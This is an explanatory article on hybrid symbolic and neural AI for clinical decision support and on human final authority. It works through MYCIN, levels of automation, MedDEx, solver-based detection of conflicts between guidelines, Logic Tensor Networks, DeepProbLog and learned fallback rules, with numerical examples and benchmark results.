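# Hybrid symbolic and neural AI for decision support, and the case for human final authority

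## What are hybrid AI, decision support and final authority?

Hybrid AI, also known as neurosymbolic AI, combines symbolic AI with neural models. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit rules, facts or logical formulas and derives conclusions from them. Neural models, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, learn their behaviour from data and store what they have learned in numerical weights.

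Much of the interest in hybrid systems concerns decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that someone else makes, such as a doctor's choice of drug or a security analyst's choice of which alert to open first. Many people who build, use or regulate such software think a human should have the final say. It is harder to say whether this arrangement produces good decisions, and the question is easily confused without clear definitions.

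### Symbolic AI and the example of MYCIN

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on which antimicrobial drugs to give patients with severe infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the group's book about the project, divides this decision into four steps. The physician decides whether the infection is serious enough to treat, works out which organism is probably causing it, lists the drugs that might work, and picks the best one for the patient given allergies, age and kidney function. Laboratories usually needed a day or two to identify an organism. Very sick patients could not wait that long, so physicians had to prescribe on partial evidence. In a 1972 study the chapter cites, an expert panel judged only 13% of antimicrobial treatment decisions at one community hospital to be rational and 66% to be clearly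 irrational.

MYCIN was an expert system, a kind of symbolic AI with two main parts: a knowledge base of rules and facts, and an inference engine that applies them. It had about 500 rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints one of them, RULE036, which reads roughly: if the organism is Gram-negative (a result from a staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

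The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). When a rule has several conditions joined by "and", the engine takes the lowest certainty factor among them and multiplies it by the rule's own. If the stain and the shape are certain but the evidence on oxygen has a certainty factor of 0.8, RULE036 supports *Bacteroides* at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The builders based certainty factors loosely on probability theory, but the factors are not strictly probabilities.

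The engine works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it retrieves every rule whose conclusion concerns identity. If a condition in one of those rules is still unknown, finding it out becomes a new goal with its own rules. When no rule can settle the condition, the engine prompts the physician, and if the physician doesn't know either, it skips the rule that needed it. In van Melle's sample consultation, the patient is a 55-year-old man with an unidentified Gram-negative rod in his blood. After a long series of questions, the program listed four likely bacteria and recommended a single drug, gentamicin, to cover all four. The dose was 119 mg intravenously every eight hours for ten days, with a note to modify it in renal failure.

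A physician could check the program's reasoning. Typing WHY in reply to a question brought up the rule that had prompted it, and typing WHY again brought up the rule above that. Typing HOW showed how the program had reached an earlier conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program named the relevant rule and the condition that had failed (the organism had to be round, but it was a rod). *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, concedes that many rules left out the medical reasons that had led an expert to write them, so a physician could see which rule the program had used without learning why anyone should believe it.

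*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979, reports a blinded comparison of MYCIN's prescriptions with human ones. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. For each case the researchers collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, one each from five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one prescriber was a computer program.

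MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 (65%), while the five faculty members averaged 55.5% and the student got 30%. But the best faculty member received only two fewer acceptable ratings than MYCIN, and the researchers noted that ten cases are few, so the safer conclusion is that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists. The raters also disagreed a good deal with one another. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the eight raters would have done. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated the prescription unacceptable.

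The test graded only the written advice. It did not measure what physicians given that advice would have prescribed or what would have happened to their patients. Yu and colleagues left both questions for later work in a clinic.

That work never took place. The group gave up its plan to try MYCIN on hospital wards, and *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, describes the reasons as mundane. Most physicians were satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To use MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long list of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take half an hour or more on a busy machine. Two of the medical experts were leaving, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested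 in other problems. Active work on the program stopped in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of its knowledge out of date.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians, who rated possible features of an advice program on a scale from −2 to 2. The ability to explain its advice ranked highest, at 1.42, while never making a mistake in treatment planning scored −0.25. The sample probably leaned towards physicians interested in computing, since 85 of them had signed up for a course on medical computing. But the ranking fits their position, because anyone who acts on a recommendation has to answer for it and needs to know what it is based on.

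### What neural models add

Several of MYCIN's troubles arose because the program could work only with facts that a person had already put into its vocabulary. The Stanford group tried using software to extract facts from written case descriptions. The facts it extracted were largely correct, but it missed many. Each rule also had to come from an expert, usually working with an engineer, a process that *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. And rules cover only what their writers thought of. When the computer scientist John McCarthy mischievously told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, the liquid that surrounds a fetus, the program accepted it.

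A neural model, by contrast, is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the function's output with examples and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody has to write down what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray or the different ways doctors abbreviate "no known allergies". The trained model can handle text, images and speech that are messy or incomplete. Given a page of clinical notes, a language model can extract most of the answers that MYCIN's users had to type one at a time.

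The neural model lacks MYCIN's trail of explicit steps. Its internals are numbers, with no equivalent of RULE036 that a person could read and dispute. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, and they may be good ones, but they come from the same weights as the answer and are not guaranteed to describe how the model reached it. The model can also produce false statements as fluently as true ones.

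Hybrid AI combines symbolic and neural methods. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) describe the aim as using the strengths of each approach to offset the weaknesses of the other. Symbolic AI reasons soundly but is brittle when information is incomplete, and can become too slow to compute in complex settings. Neural models learn well from data but often lack explicit reasoning that a person can follow. In one common design, a neural model turns a document into facts and a rule-based program draws the conclusions. Scaraggi and colleagues also note that symbols can give people and machines a shared vocabulary. For example, a physician can correct "Gram-negative" to "Gram-positive", but it is much less clear how she would correct a neural network's weights.

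### Decision support and automated decision-making

"Hybrid" describes how a system produces its output, whereas decision support and automated decision-making differ in what happens to that output. In decision support, a person receives the recommendation and makes the decision, while in automated decision-making the output takes effect by itself. MYCIN supports a decision if its gentamicin recommendation appears on a screen for a physician to consider. If the same 500-rule program were connected to the hospital pharmacy and an infusion pump, it would be making the decision.

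Decision support takes several forms. MYCIN imitated a consultant whom a physician calls in for an opinion. Its successor ONCOCIN, which entered limited use at a Stanford cancer clinic in 1981, produced a chemotherapy plan while the physician filled in the patient's record, and the physician could then agree with the plan or modify it. ONCOCIN's developers experimented with a version that gave no advice unless the physician's plan was significantly worse than its own. The physician made the decision in all of these designs, but the program influenced the starting point more in some than in others.

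### Final authority

Final authority is the power to accept, change or reject a recommendation before it takes effect. A physician with final authority over the gentamicin order can sign it as it stands, lower the dose because the patient's kidneys are failing, or prescribe something else. Someone who can cancel the order only after the drug is in the patient's bloodstream can limit the damage but does not have final authority.

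Under this definition, a person has final authority if they hold the power, however well they use it. A physician who signs every order without reading it still has final authority, though this may not benefit the patient.

People often confuse final authority with other roles a human can have alongside a machine, such as watching it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which automation had left operators with very high responsibility and very little to do. Such an operator may see everything the system does, but a nurse who sees a wrong dose on a monitor has no authority over it unless she can also stop it.

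Being consulted is also different from having final authority. A hospital could build software that collects the physician's opinion, weighs it alongside the laboratory results and then issues the order. Even if her opinion influenced every order, the software would make the final decision. MYCIN was likewise only consulted, since the physician could ignore its advice.

Courts, employers and patients assign responsibility for an error afterwards, and they can assign it to someone who had no way of preventing the error. With MYCIN, the physician who would answer for the prescription also wrote it. But responsibility can be separated from the power to decide, as when a hospital lets software set the dose and keeps the physician's name on the chart.

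### In the loop, on the loop, and full automation

The practice of grading how much a machine does and how much is left to a person goes back to undersea engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely operated vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and fully independent robots did not yet exist, so it was practical to give some of the work to a computer and keep a human in charge of the rest. This work produced a ten-level scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later generalized in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The right-hand column below applies each level to the patient who may need gentamicin.

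| Level | What the computer does | The antibiotic decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The physician works out drug and dose unaided |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every available drug |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows a shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows gentamicin, 119 mg; the physician writes the order |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The order waits for the physician's signature, then goes through |
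| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The order goes through in ten minutes unless the physician cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The pump starts and the physician gets a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The pump starts; the physician finds out if she looks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer determines that it should | The pump starts; a message goes out only if the program's criteria call for one |
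| 10 | Decides and acts without any human involvement | The pump starts, and the physician has no part in it |

MYCIN belongs at level 4. The scale can also apply to each function of a system separately, since designers can choose which functions to automate and how far, as Parasuraman and colleagues stress. A hospital might fully automate the collection of laboratory results and leave the choice of drug at level 4. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes the human's work as well as taking some of it away, and can create new demands for coordination.

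Current discussions mostly use three coarser categories. Writers draw the boundaries differently, so any match with the ten levels is approximate.

A human is in the loop when someone must act before each decision takes effect, as at levels 2 to 5. The physician decides whether the patient gets gentamicin, and if she is called away, he gets nothing until she or a colleague decides. For a patient with meningitis, that delay is dangerous in itself.

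With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a human watches and can intervene, as at levels 6 and 7. The program's decision stands unless the physician objects, so her absence has the opposite result, and the patient gets the drug. At level 6 she still has final authority, because she can cancel the order within the ten minutes and write a different one. At level 7 she has lost it for the first dose, which is already running when the message arrives, but she keeps it for the rest of the ten-day course. Whether a human on the loop has final authority therefore depends on whether she can intervene before the system's action takes effect.

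Under full automation the system decides and acts, and no human has the job of approving or stopping individual decisions. Level 10 fits this description fully, and levels 8 and 9 come close because a physician who is not told about a decision has little chance to step in. People still make decisions, but earlier and for many cases at once, when they write the rules, choose the training data or agree to install the system.

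Three more terms describe what can happen when a person and a system work on the same decision. An override is a human decision that differs from the system's recommendation, such as the physician's choice of a lower dose. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone.

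## How does a hybrid system arrive at a recommendation?

MYCIN's users typed in the facts, and its rules derived a recommendation from them. In a hybrid system, a neural model supplies some or all of the facts, and engineers have connected neural models to rules in different ways. Some systems run the rules on every case and rely on their answer. Others run the rules on every case but use their answer only when the neural model is uncertain. A third group uses rules only during training, so no rules run on a patient's case. Anyone who reviews a recommendation needs to know which arrangement produced it, because that determines where an error could originate and which steps a person can inspect.

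The table below lists, for five designs, the part that reads the case, the part that reasons about it, and the part that determines the final recommendation.

| Design | Reads | Reasons | Fixes the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract facts, then execute rules | Language model | Rule executor | The executor narrows the options, and the language model writes the plan |
| Formalise text, then check it | Language model | Solver | A person, once the solver has exposed a conflict |
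| Train a network with rules | Neural network | The same network | The same network |
| Run a logic program on probabilities | Neural network | Logic program | Whoever sets the priorities and the threshold for acting |
| Use learned rules as a fallback | Classifier and rules, separately | Classifier and rules, separately | The classifier if its confidence is high enough, otherwise the rules |

Many surveys sort hybrid systems into six types that the computer scientist Henry Kautz presented in 2020. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024) explains that in one type, Neuro|Symbolic, a network turns raw input such as an image into symbols and a symbolic program reasons with them. Extracting facts, formalising text and feeding probabilities into a logic program all fit that description. In another type, Neuro_Symbolic, the rules become part of the network's training.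 Learned rules that take over from an uncertain classifier have no obvious place in the scheme, and Scaraggi and colleagues note that the field has no universally accepted taxonomy.

### Extracting facts and executing rules

A clinical guideline often amounts to a flow chart, with rules such as "if the cancer has reached this stage and carries that mutation, give this treatment." A language model can read the guideline and the patient's record and write a plan, but it may follow the wrong branch even when it has the patient's facts right. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MedDEx, in which a language model only extracts the facts and writes up the result. In between, a rule executor follows the flow chart. This is a program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same facts.

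Before MedDEx can handle any patient, someone has to turn the guideline into a rule pack. The rule pack has three parts: a list of the conditions the guideline refers to (P), rules that calculate further values from raw evidence (F), and a graph whose branches test the conditions and whose end points are treatment decisions (G). Two AI coding assistants, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, drafted the code. Lu and colleagues then ran structural audits, tried the rules on examples from the guidelines, and reviewed the code themselves. They do not count these checks as independent clinical validation.

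For each patient, MedDEx goes through four steps:

```
(ŝ, e) = M(READ, x, P)
s      = ŝ ∪ F(e)
O      = R(s)
y      = M(WRITE, x, s, G_O)
```

M is the language model, R is the rule executor and x is the patient's record. In one case from Lu and colleagues, the record describes a 1.8 cm lung adenocarcinoma, a common kind of lung cancer, with a mutation called EGFR L858R. Surgeons have removed the lobe that contained the tumour and found cancer in one of two hilar lymph nodes, which lie where the airways enter the lung.

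In the first step, the language model assigns each condition on the list a value from a fixed set. These values, such as "yes" for curative surgery and "EGFR L858R" for driver mutation, are the ŝ in the formula. For some conditions, such as mutation status, the model can enter "unknown". Where a condition requires a calculation, the model only copies out the evidence (e), such as the tumour's size and the positive node.

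The second step calculates the cancer's stage. Oncologists stage lung cancer with three codes: T for the tumour's size and local spread, N for the lymph nodes, and M for spread to distant parts of the body. MedDEx's stage calculator starts with the tumour's size, 1.8 cm, which falls in category T1b. Invasion of the chest wall would have raised the category, but there is none in the record. For N, the calculator uses the most advanced group of nodes with confirmed cancer, here the hilar nodes, which gives N1. It finds no confirmed distant disease, which gives M0. The stage and the extracted values together form the patient state, s.

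In the third step the executor tests nine entry conditions in a fixed order and stops at the first one that holds. The first five require distant spread, so this patient doesn't meet them. He meets the sixth, which requires completed curative surgery and no distant spread, so the executor returns the branch for adjuvant therapy, meaning treatment after surgery to reduce the risk of relapse. The order matters because a patient can meet several conditions. A patient whose cancer has spread, carries a driver mutation and has progressed despite treatment meets four of the nine, and she gets the branch written for her situation only because the executor tests that branch's condition first.

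In the last step, the language model receives the record, the patient state and the guideline text for the chosen branch (G_O). It then writes a plan for at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets EGFR-mutated tumours. The treating clinician had chosen the same plan.

The rules therefore fixed the kind of treatment, and the language model picked the drug from the guideline text for that kind. If a branch permits a single decision, the model only words it, but if several remain, the model chooses among them. The published algorithm ends with the model's text, so no later step checks it against the decisions the executor permitted. The model also does more than extract information in the reading step. For two of the three guideline collections in Lu and colleagues' tests, it still has to judge whether a clinical condition holds.

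Because MedDEx records each step separately, a reviewer can see how a misreading by the model would affect later steps, even when the executor follows its rules correctly. If the model had missed the positive node, as another system in the comparison did, the calculator would have produced N0 instead of N1, but the patient would still have reached the postoperative branch. If the model had overlooked the surgery, the executor would have gone on to the ninth condition and classified the tumour as resectable, and the plan would have been for a patient who still needed an operation.

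MedDEx requires precise values, but patients describe "mild" breathlessness and pain that comes "on and off". Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, keep some of that vagueness by giving each extracted fact a weight between 0 and 1. Their example is a 58-year-old smoker with chest heaviness when he climbs stairs. A language model extracts the symptoms, test results and risk factors, and a second pass checks each one against the note. If the first pass had invented nausea, the second would remove it because the man denied having any. Chest pain gets a weight of 0.8. Guideline rules then combine the weighted facts into scores of 0.72 for stable angina, 0.18 for chest pain that does not come from the heart and 0.10 for a heart attack.

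A cardiologist who finds the pain atypical can lower the weight of that symptom. The system then reruns the rules, the angina score drops to 0.55, and the recommendation changes from immediate angiography (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries) to a treadmill test. Correcting a premise gives her more precise control than accepting or rejecting the whole recommendation.

### Formalising guidelines and checking them with a solver

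MedDEx follows one guideline at a time, but a patient with diabetes, heart failure and weak kidneys falls under several, usually written by separate specialist societies. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, built a pipeline that searches guidelines for conflicting recommendations. They applied it to twelve Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys.

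The pipeline begins with formalisation, the translation of ordinary language into rules or logic that a program can execute. A filter keeps the drug recommendations that state both whom they cover and what to do, and groups those with similar wording. Three language-model agents then work in sequence:

1. The entity agent matches each medical term to a code in a standard vocabulary, so that two names for one drug become the same item.
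2. The predicate agent turns these items into statements that can be true or false of a patient. "Type 2 diabetes" becomes HAS(type 2 diabetes), and a laboratory measurement becomes a comparison such as VALUE(eGFR) < 45. The eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood, and lower values are worse.
3. The rule agent joins the statements into a condition, C, and attaches an action, A, from a fixed list that includes "recommend", "consider", "avoid" and "contraindicate". To contraindicate a drug is to prohibit it absolutely.

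Each recommendation now has the form C ⇒ A, which a solver can process. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, or what follows from them. Xie and Du's pipeline uses a solver called Z3 to compare pairs of rules. For two rules with conditions C₁ and C₂, Z3 searches for a possible patient who satisfies C₁ but not C₂, then one who satisfies C₂ but not C₁, then one who satisfies both. If the first search finds no one, every patient covered by the first rule is also covered by the second. If the last search finds no one, the rules never apply to the same patient and cannot conflict.

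One rule in the collection recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for patients with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease whose eGFR is between 30 and 45. Another contraindicates the drug for patients with symptomatic hypotension, meaning blood pressure low enough to cause symptoms such as dizziness. All three searches succeed because a patient could meet only the first rule's conditions, only the second's, or both. A person with diabetes, an eGFR of 40 and dizzy spells from low blood pressure would meet both. Xie and Du call this a local conflict because the conditions overlap, neither set contains the other, and the actions are opposite.

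The pipeline assigns other labels when the rules' conditions are related differently. Two rules cover exactly the same patients, those with an eGFR below 15 or on dialysis, but one recommends continuing the SGLT2 inhibitor and the other recommends stopping it. This is an intrinsic conflict. When one rule contraindicates metformin below an eGFR of 30 and another only advises avoiding it below 45, every patient covered by the first is also covered by the second and gets two instructions of different strength. Xie and Du call this an implication conflict. After people had corrected the agents' translation errors, Z3 found 37 intrinsic conflicts, 115 implication conflicts and 2,442 local conflicts. Local conflicts are also hard for readers to notice, since each guideline may be sensible for the patients it was written for.

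Z3's results are certain only for the formalised rules, and a mistranslated sentence can hide a conflict or create one. A single possible patient is also enough to establish a conflict, so the results don't show how often doctors meet such patients, if ever.

The pipeline makes no recommendation for the person with both conditions. The first rule is meant to protect long-term kidney health and the second to keep the circulation safe in the immediate term, but neither formula ranks one aim above the other. Xie and Du treat the flagged conflict as a prompt for someone to set a clinical priority.

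### Training a network with rules

MedDEx and the conflict pipeline keep their rules in a separate program. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) uses rules to train the neural network itself.

Training adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps, so it needs an error that varies smoothly. In ordinary logic, a case either satisfies a rule or breaks it, so the error would jump. Logic Tensor Networks instead use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A neural network supplies the truth values of the basic statements. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), for example, a network gives each loan application a truth value for the statement "approved".

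The logical words become arithmetic. If two statements have truth values a and b, one common choice makes "not a" equal to 1 − a, "a and b" equal to ab, and "a or b" equal to a + b − ab. "a implies b" means the same as "not a, or b", and substituting gives

(1 − a) + b − (1 − a)b = 1 − a + ab

For example, a rule might be that if a patient is allergic to penicillin, amoxicillin (a penicillin) is unsuitable. Halfway through training, a network gives "allergic" a truth value of 0.9 and "unsuitable" 0.4 for one patient. The rule's truth value for this patient is 1 − 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.4) = 0.46. The training procedure uses the shortfall from full truth, 0.54, as a measure of how badly the network's two outputs fit the rule.

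In a simplified version of the method, the procedure adds the shortfall to the usual training error:

loss = data loss + λ × (1 − truth of the rule)

The data loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in the training examples. The designer chooses the weight λ. If the data loss is 0.20 and λ is 0.5, the total is 0.20 + (0.5 × 0.54) = 0.47. Badreddine and colleagues instead write the labelled examples as logical statements too, such as "every positive example belongs to class A", and define the loss as 1 minus the combined truth of all the statements. Either way, breaking a rule raises the loss but remains possible. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes the method as relaxing logical constraints into a loss function.

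A rule usually covers many patients, so the procedure has to combine many truth values into one. Suppose that three patients score 0.46, 1 and 1. A plain average gives 0.82, which makes the bad case look minor, while the minimum, 0.46, ignores the two good ones. Badreddine and colleagues use a formula between these extremes:

truth of "for all" = 1 − (average of (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the result for the three patients is 0.69. Larger values of p bring the result closer to the minimum, so p determines how strictly the network must satisfy the rule in every case.

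The arithmetic also determines how the network corrects a violation. In the allergy example, raising "unsuitable" from 0.4 to 0.5 lifts the truth of the rule from 0.46 to 0.55, while lowering "allergic" from 0.9 to 0.8 lifts it to 0.52. Training can therefore satisfy the rule by raising the conclusion or by lowering the premise. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) finds that training on such a rule mostly lowers the premise when both values are usually near 0, as they would be for a rare allergy. The labelled examples have to counteract this, or the network may satisfy the rule by failing to recognise allergies.

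Once training ends, the network processes a new patient's data without running any rule that could stop it from recommending amoxicillin to someone it has just identified as allergic. A designer can still use the rule as a test, because Logic Tensor Networks can compute the truth value of any formula for a new case. For example, a hospital could flag every patient for whom the allergy rule scores below 0.8, but someone would have to decide to build that extra safeguard.

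### Running a logic program on probabilities

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) applies the rules to every case and represents the network's uncertainty as probabilities. It extends ProbLog, a language for logic programs in which each basic fact has a probability, by using neural networks to produce some of those probabilities.

A simplified version of the conflict between kidney disease and low blood pressure shows how this works. One rule recommends a drug for kidney disease, and another contraindicates it in low blood pressure. Suppose that a neural model has processed a patient's notes and given kidney disease a probability of 0.9 and low blood pressure a probability of 0.3. The program would look roughly like this:

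```
0.9 :: kidney_disease.
0.3 :: low_blood_pressure.

recommend      :- kidney_disease.
contraindicate :- low_blood_pressure.
clear          :- recommend, \+ contraindicate.
conflict       :- recommend, contraindicate.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and "\+" means "not". The network supplies the two numbers, and a programmer writes the four rules.

To find the probability of "clear", ProbLog first gathers the facts and rules that bear on it. It rewrites them as one formula over the basic facts, in which "clear" is true exactly when the patient has kidney disease and does not have low blood pressure. It then compiles the formula into a diagram that it can evaluate efficiently, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or". For a program this small, a person can get the same result by listing all the patient's possible states, which Manhaeve and colleagues call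 possible worlds.

| Kidney disease | Low blood pressure | Probability | What the rules give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | Recommendation without conflict |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | Conflict |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | Contraindication only |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | Neither rule applies |

The drug therefore has a clear recommendation with probability 0.63, the rules conflict with probability 0.27, and no recommendation applies with probability 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10.

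The multiplication assumes that the two conditions are independent, meaning that having one makes the other neither more nor less likely. ProbLog assumes this about all its basic probabilistic facts, but it may not hold for real patients. If low blood pressure occurred only in people with kidney disease, the probability of conflict would rise to 0.30, and the chance of a clear recommendation would be 0.60. If the two conditions overlapped as little as these numbers allow, the probability of conflict would fall to 0.20, and the chance of a clear recommendation would be 0.70. A programmer who knows about such a link can include it, for instance by adding a fact on which both conditions depend.

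Logic Tensor Networks would also multiply 0.9 by 0.3 to evaluate "kidney disease and low blood pressure", but their numbers have a different meaning. A probability of 0.9 expresses uncertainty about a statement that is either true or false. A fuzzy value of 0.9 can mean that a statement is largely true, and Fan and colleagues' weights partly reflect words like "mild" and "occasional". This difference affects the result for "kidney disease and kidney disease". ProbLog gives a probability of 0.9 because it counts the repeated fact only once, whereas the fuzzy product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. MYCIN would have taken the lower of the two values, which is also 0.9 here, but for kidney disease and low blood pressure it would have given 0.3 rather than 0.27.

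Measuring the patient's blood pressure can reduce the uncertainty in the example. If it is normal, the two rules don't conflict, and the probability that the drug is clearly recommended is 0.9. If it is low, the probability that the rules conflict rises from 0.27 to 0.9, and the physician still doesn't know whether to prescribe the drug.

The rules don't settle her decision, because neither states which aim matters more. A programmer could add a rule that contraindications always take priority. The program would then recommend the drug with probability 0.63 and advise against it with probability 0.30. With the opposite priority, it would recommend the drug with probability 0.9. ProbLog can compute both versions equally well, and neither contains a contradiction.

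Putting numbers on the two aims makes the missing judgement easier to see. Let B be the benefit of the drug to someone with kidney disease and H the harm to someone with low blood pressure, and assume that the two add up. The drug then does more good than harm on average if 0.9B is greater than 0.3H, or when H is less than three times B. The network supplies the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Medical research can supply part of B and H by showing how much kidney function the drug preserves and how often people fall. But how many falls are worth accepting for a year of better kidney function is a value judgement, and two patients with identical test results may reasonably disagree about it.

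DeepProbLog can also use its rules to train the networks that feed it. In Manhaeve and colleagues' best-known example, the program receives images of two handwritten digits along with their sum, and nobody labels the individual digits. The programmer supplies the rule for addition, and the training procedure works backwards from the sum to adjust the network that recognises digits. The trained network can then handle numbers with several digits without further training. (A correct sum does not guarantee correct digits, since 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both make 8.)

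The same procedure would apply to the drug example. If k is the probability of kidney disease and l is the probability of low blood pressure, the probability of a clear recommendation is k(1 − l). If experts had labelled this patient a clear case, training would raise k and lower l. It would change l more, because lowering l by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the result, while raising k by 0.1 adds only 0.07. The programmer's rules stay fixed, and the network learns to supply probabilities that make the rules' conclusions match the experts' labels.

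### Letting learned rules correct an uncertain classifier

In all the systems described so far, people or language models took the rules from existing knowledge. Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, instead learn the rules from patient data and use them to back up a classifier, a trained model that assigns each case to a category. They tried four kinds of classifier, one of them a neural network.

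FOLD-R++, the algorithm that learns the rules, searches the data for the test that best separates patients who have a disease from those who do not, and makes that test a condition of a rule. If the rule still catches patients it should not, the algorithm repeats the search to find exceptions, and an exception can have exceptions of its own. The finished rules have this form:

```
label(X, Class) :- Conditions(X), not Exceptions(X).
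```

Here, "not" means that the program cannot prove an exception. One rule from a breast cancer dataset labels a tumour malignant if its score for uniformity of cell size is anything other than 1, unless one of three exceptions applies. One exception requires, among other things, a score of 1 for a different cell feature.

The shortest rule comes from a dataset on chronic kidney disease. The rule labels a patient as having the disease if serum creatinine is above 1.2. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. One patient had a value of 1.3. The classifier, a support vector machine (an older kind of learned model), had labeled him as not having the disease, and the rule corrected the label.

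The hybrid system uses the classifier's answer if the classifier's confidence is above 0.6, and the rules' answer otherwise. Wielinga and Heyninck chose 0.6 after preliminary trials. They also tried a threshold that adapted to the data, but it fitted the training cases too closely. A different threshold would change which of the two answers the system uses for some patients, even with the same classifier and rules.

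These rules have less authority than a guideline. They are learned from the same records as the classifier, and when Wielinga and Heyninck repeated the experiment with different random splits of the data, they often got different rules. A learned rule may also overturn a correct answer if the algorithm missed a relevant exception.

The rules run on every patient, so the system can print an explanation even when it does not use their answer. In one breast cancer case, the classifier was almost certain that the tumour was malignant, while the rules labelled it benign. The system kept the classifier's answer, which was correct, but the available explanation supported a benign label. A physician who read only the explanation would have had reason to reject the correct answer.

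The same threshold could send uncertain cases to a physician instead of to the rules, an arrangement known as deferral. Wielinga and Heyninck's design uses the rules to decide those cases, and the physician learns that the classifier's output was uncertain only if the designer chooses to show it on the screen.

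## Are its recommendations better than those of a neural model alone?

Hybrid systems have far outperformed neural models on some tasks where the right answer follows from written rules. But most of the tests used small language models or weak classifiers, and the few that included stronger models had mixed results.

The findings are also hard to combine across studies. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks, including 123 on hybrid designs. The hybrid studies reported that the systems learned from fewer examples and produced reasoning that people could trace, but evaluation methods varied widely.

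A comparison is most informative when both systems start with the same information. If the hybrid has a guideline and the language model does not, the guideline alone could explain any difference in their recommendations.

### Following a written guideline

Lu and colleagues met this condition when they tested MedDEx, whose rule executor follows a guideline's flow chart. They gave every method the same guideline material for each case and, within each comparison, the same underlying language model. The other methods included a single model that answered directly, a system that looked up relevant passages first, and teams of model instances that played different specialists and discussed the case. All the language models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

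The largest gain came on MEGA-CDP, a benchmark of 7,458 cases based on 440 guidelines. For each case, a system receives a patient record and the relevant guideline, and must give a path through the guideline's decision tree and a conclusion. MedGUIDE, another benchmark, has 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on 53 decision trees. The table shows scores out of 100 with two of the models.

| Test | Language model | Model alone | Best rival | MedDEx |
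|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP, agreement with the conclusion | Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 83.7 | 96.3 |
| MEGA-CDP, agreement with the conclusion | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3 | 75.0 | 92.2 |
| MedGUIDE, correct answers | Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| MedGUIDE, correct answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7 | 68.9 | 69.3 |

On MEGA-CDP with Qwen3-8B, MedDEx closed about three quarters of the gap between the best rival and full agreement. The similarity between its path and the correct one improved much less, from 77.6 to 80.7. On MedGUIDE, it scored less than half a point above the best rival with either model. Lu and colleagues attribute this small margin to questions for which the rules allow several answers.

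The MEGA-CDP result is impressive, but the test suits a system that executes rules. The correct conclusions come from decision trees, and Lu and colleagues compiled MedDEx's rules from the same trees (without using the test answers). A high score therefore shows that the system follows a given guideline faithfully, but not that patients would do better.

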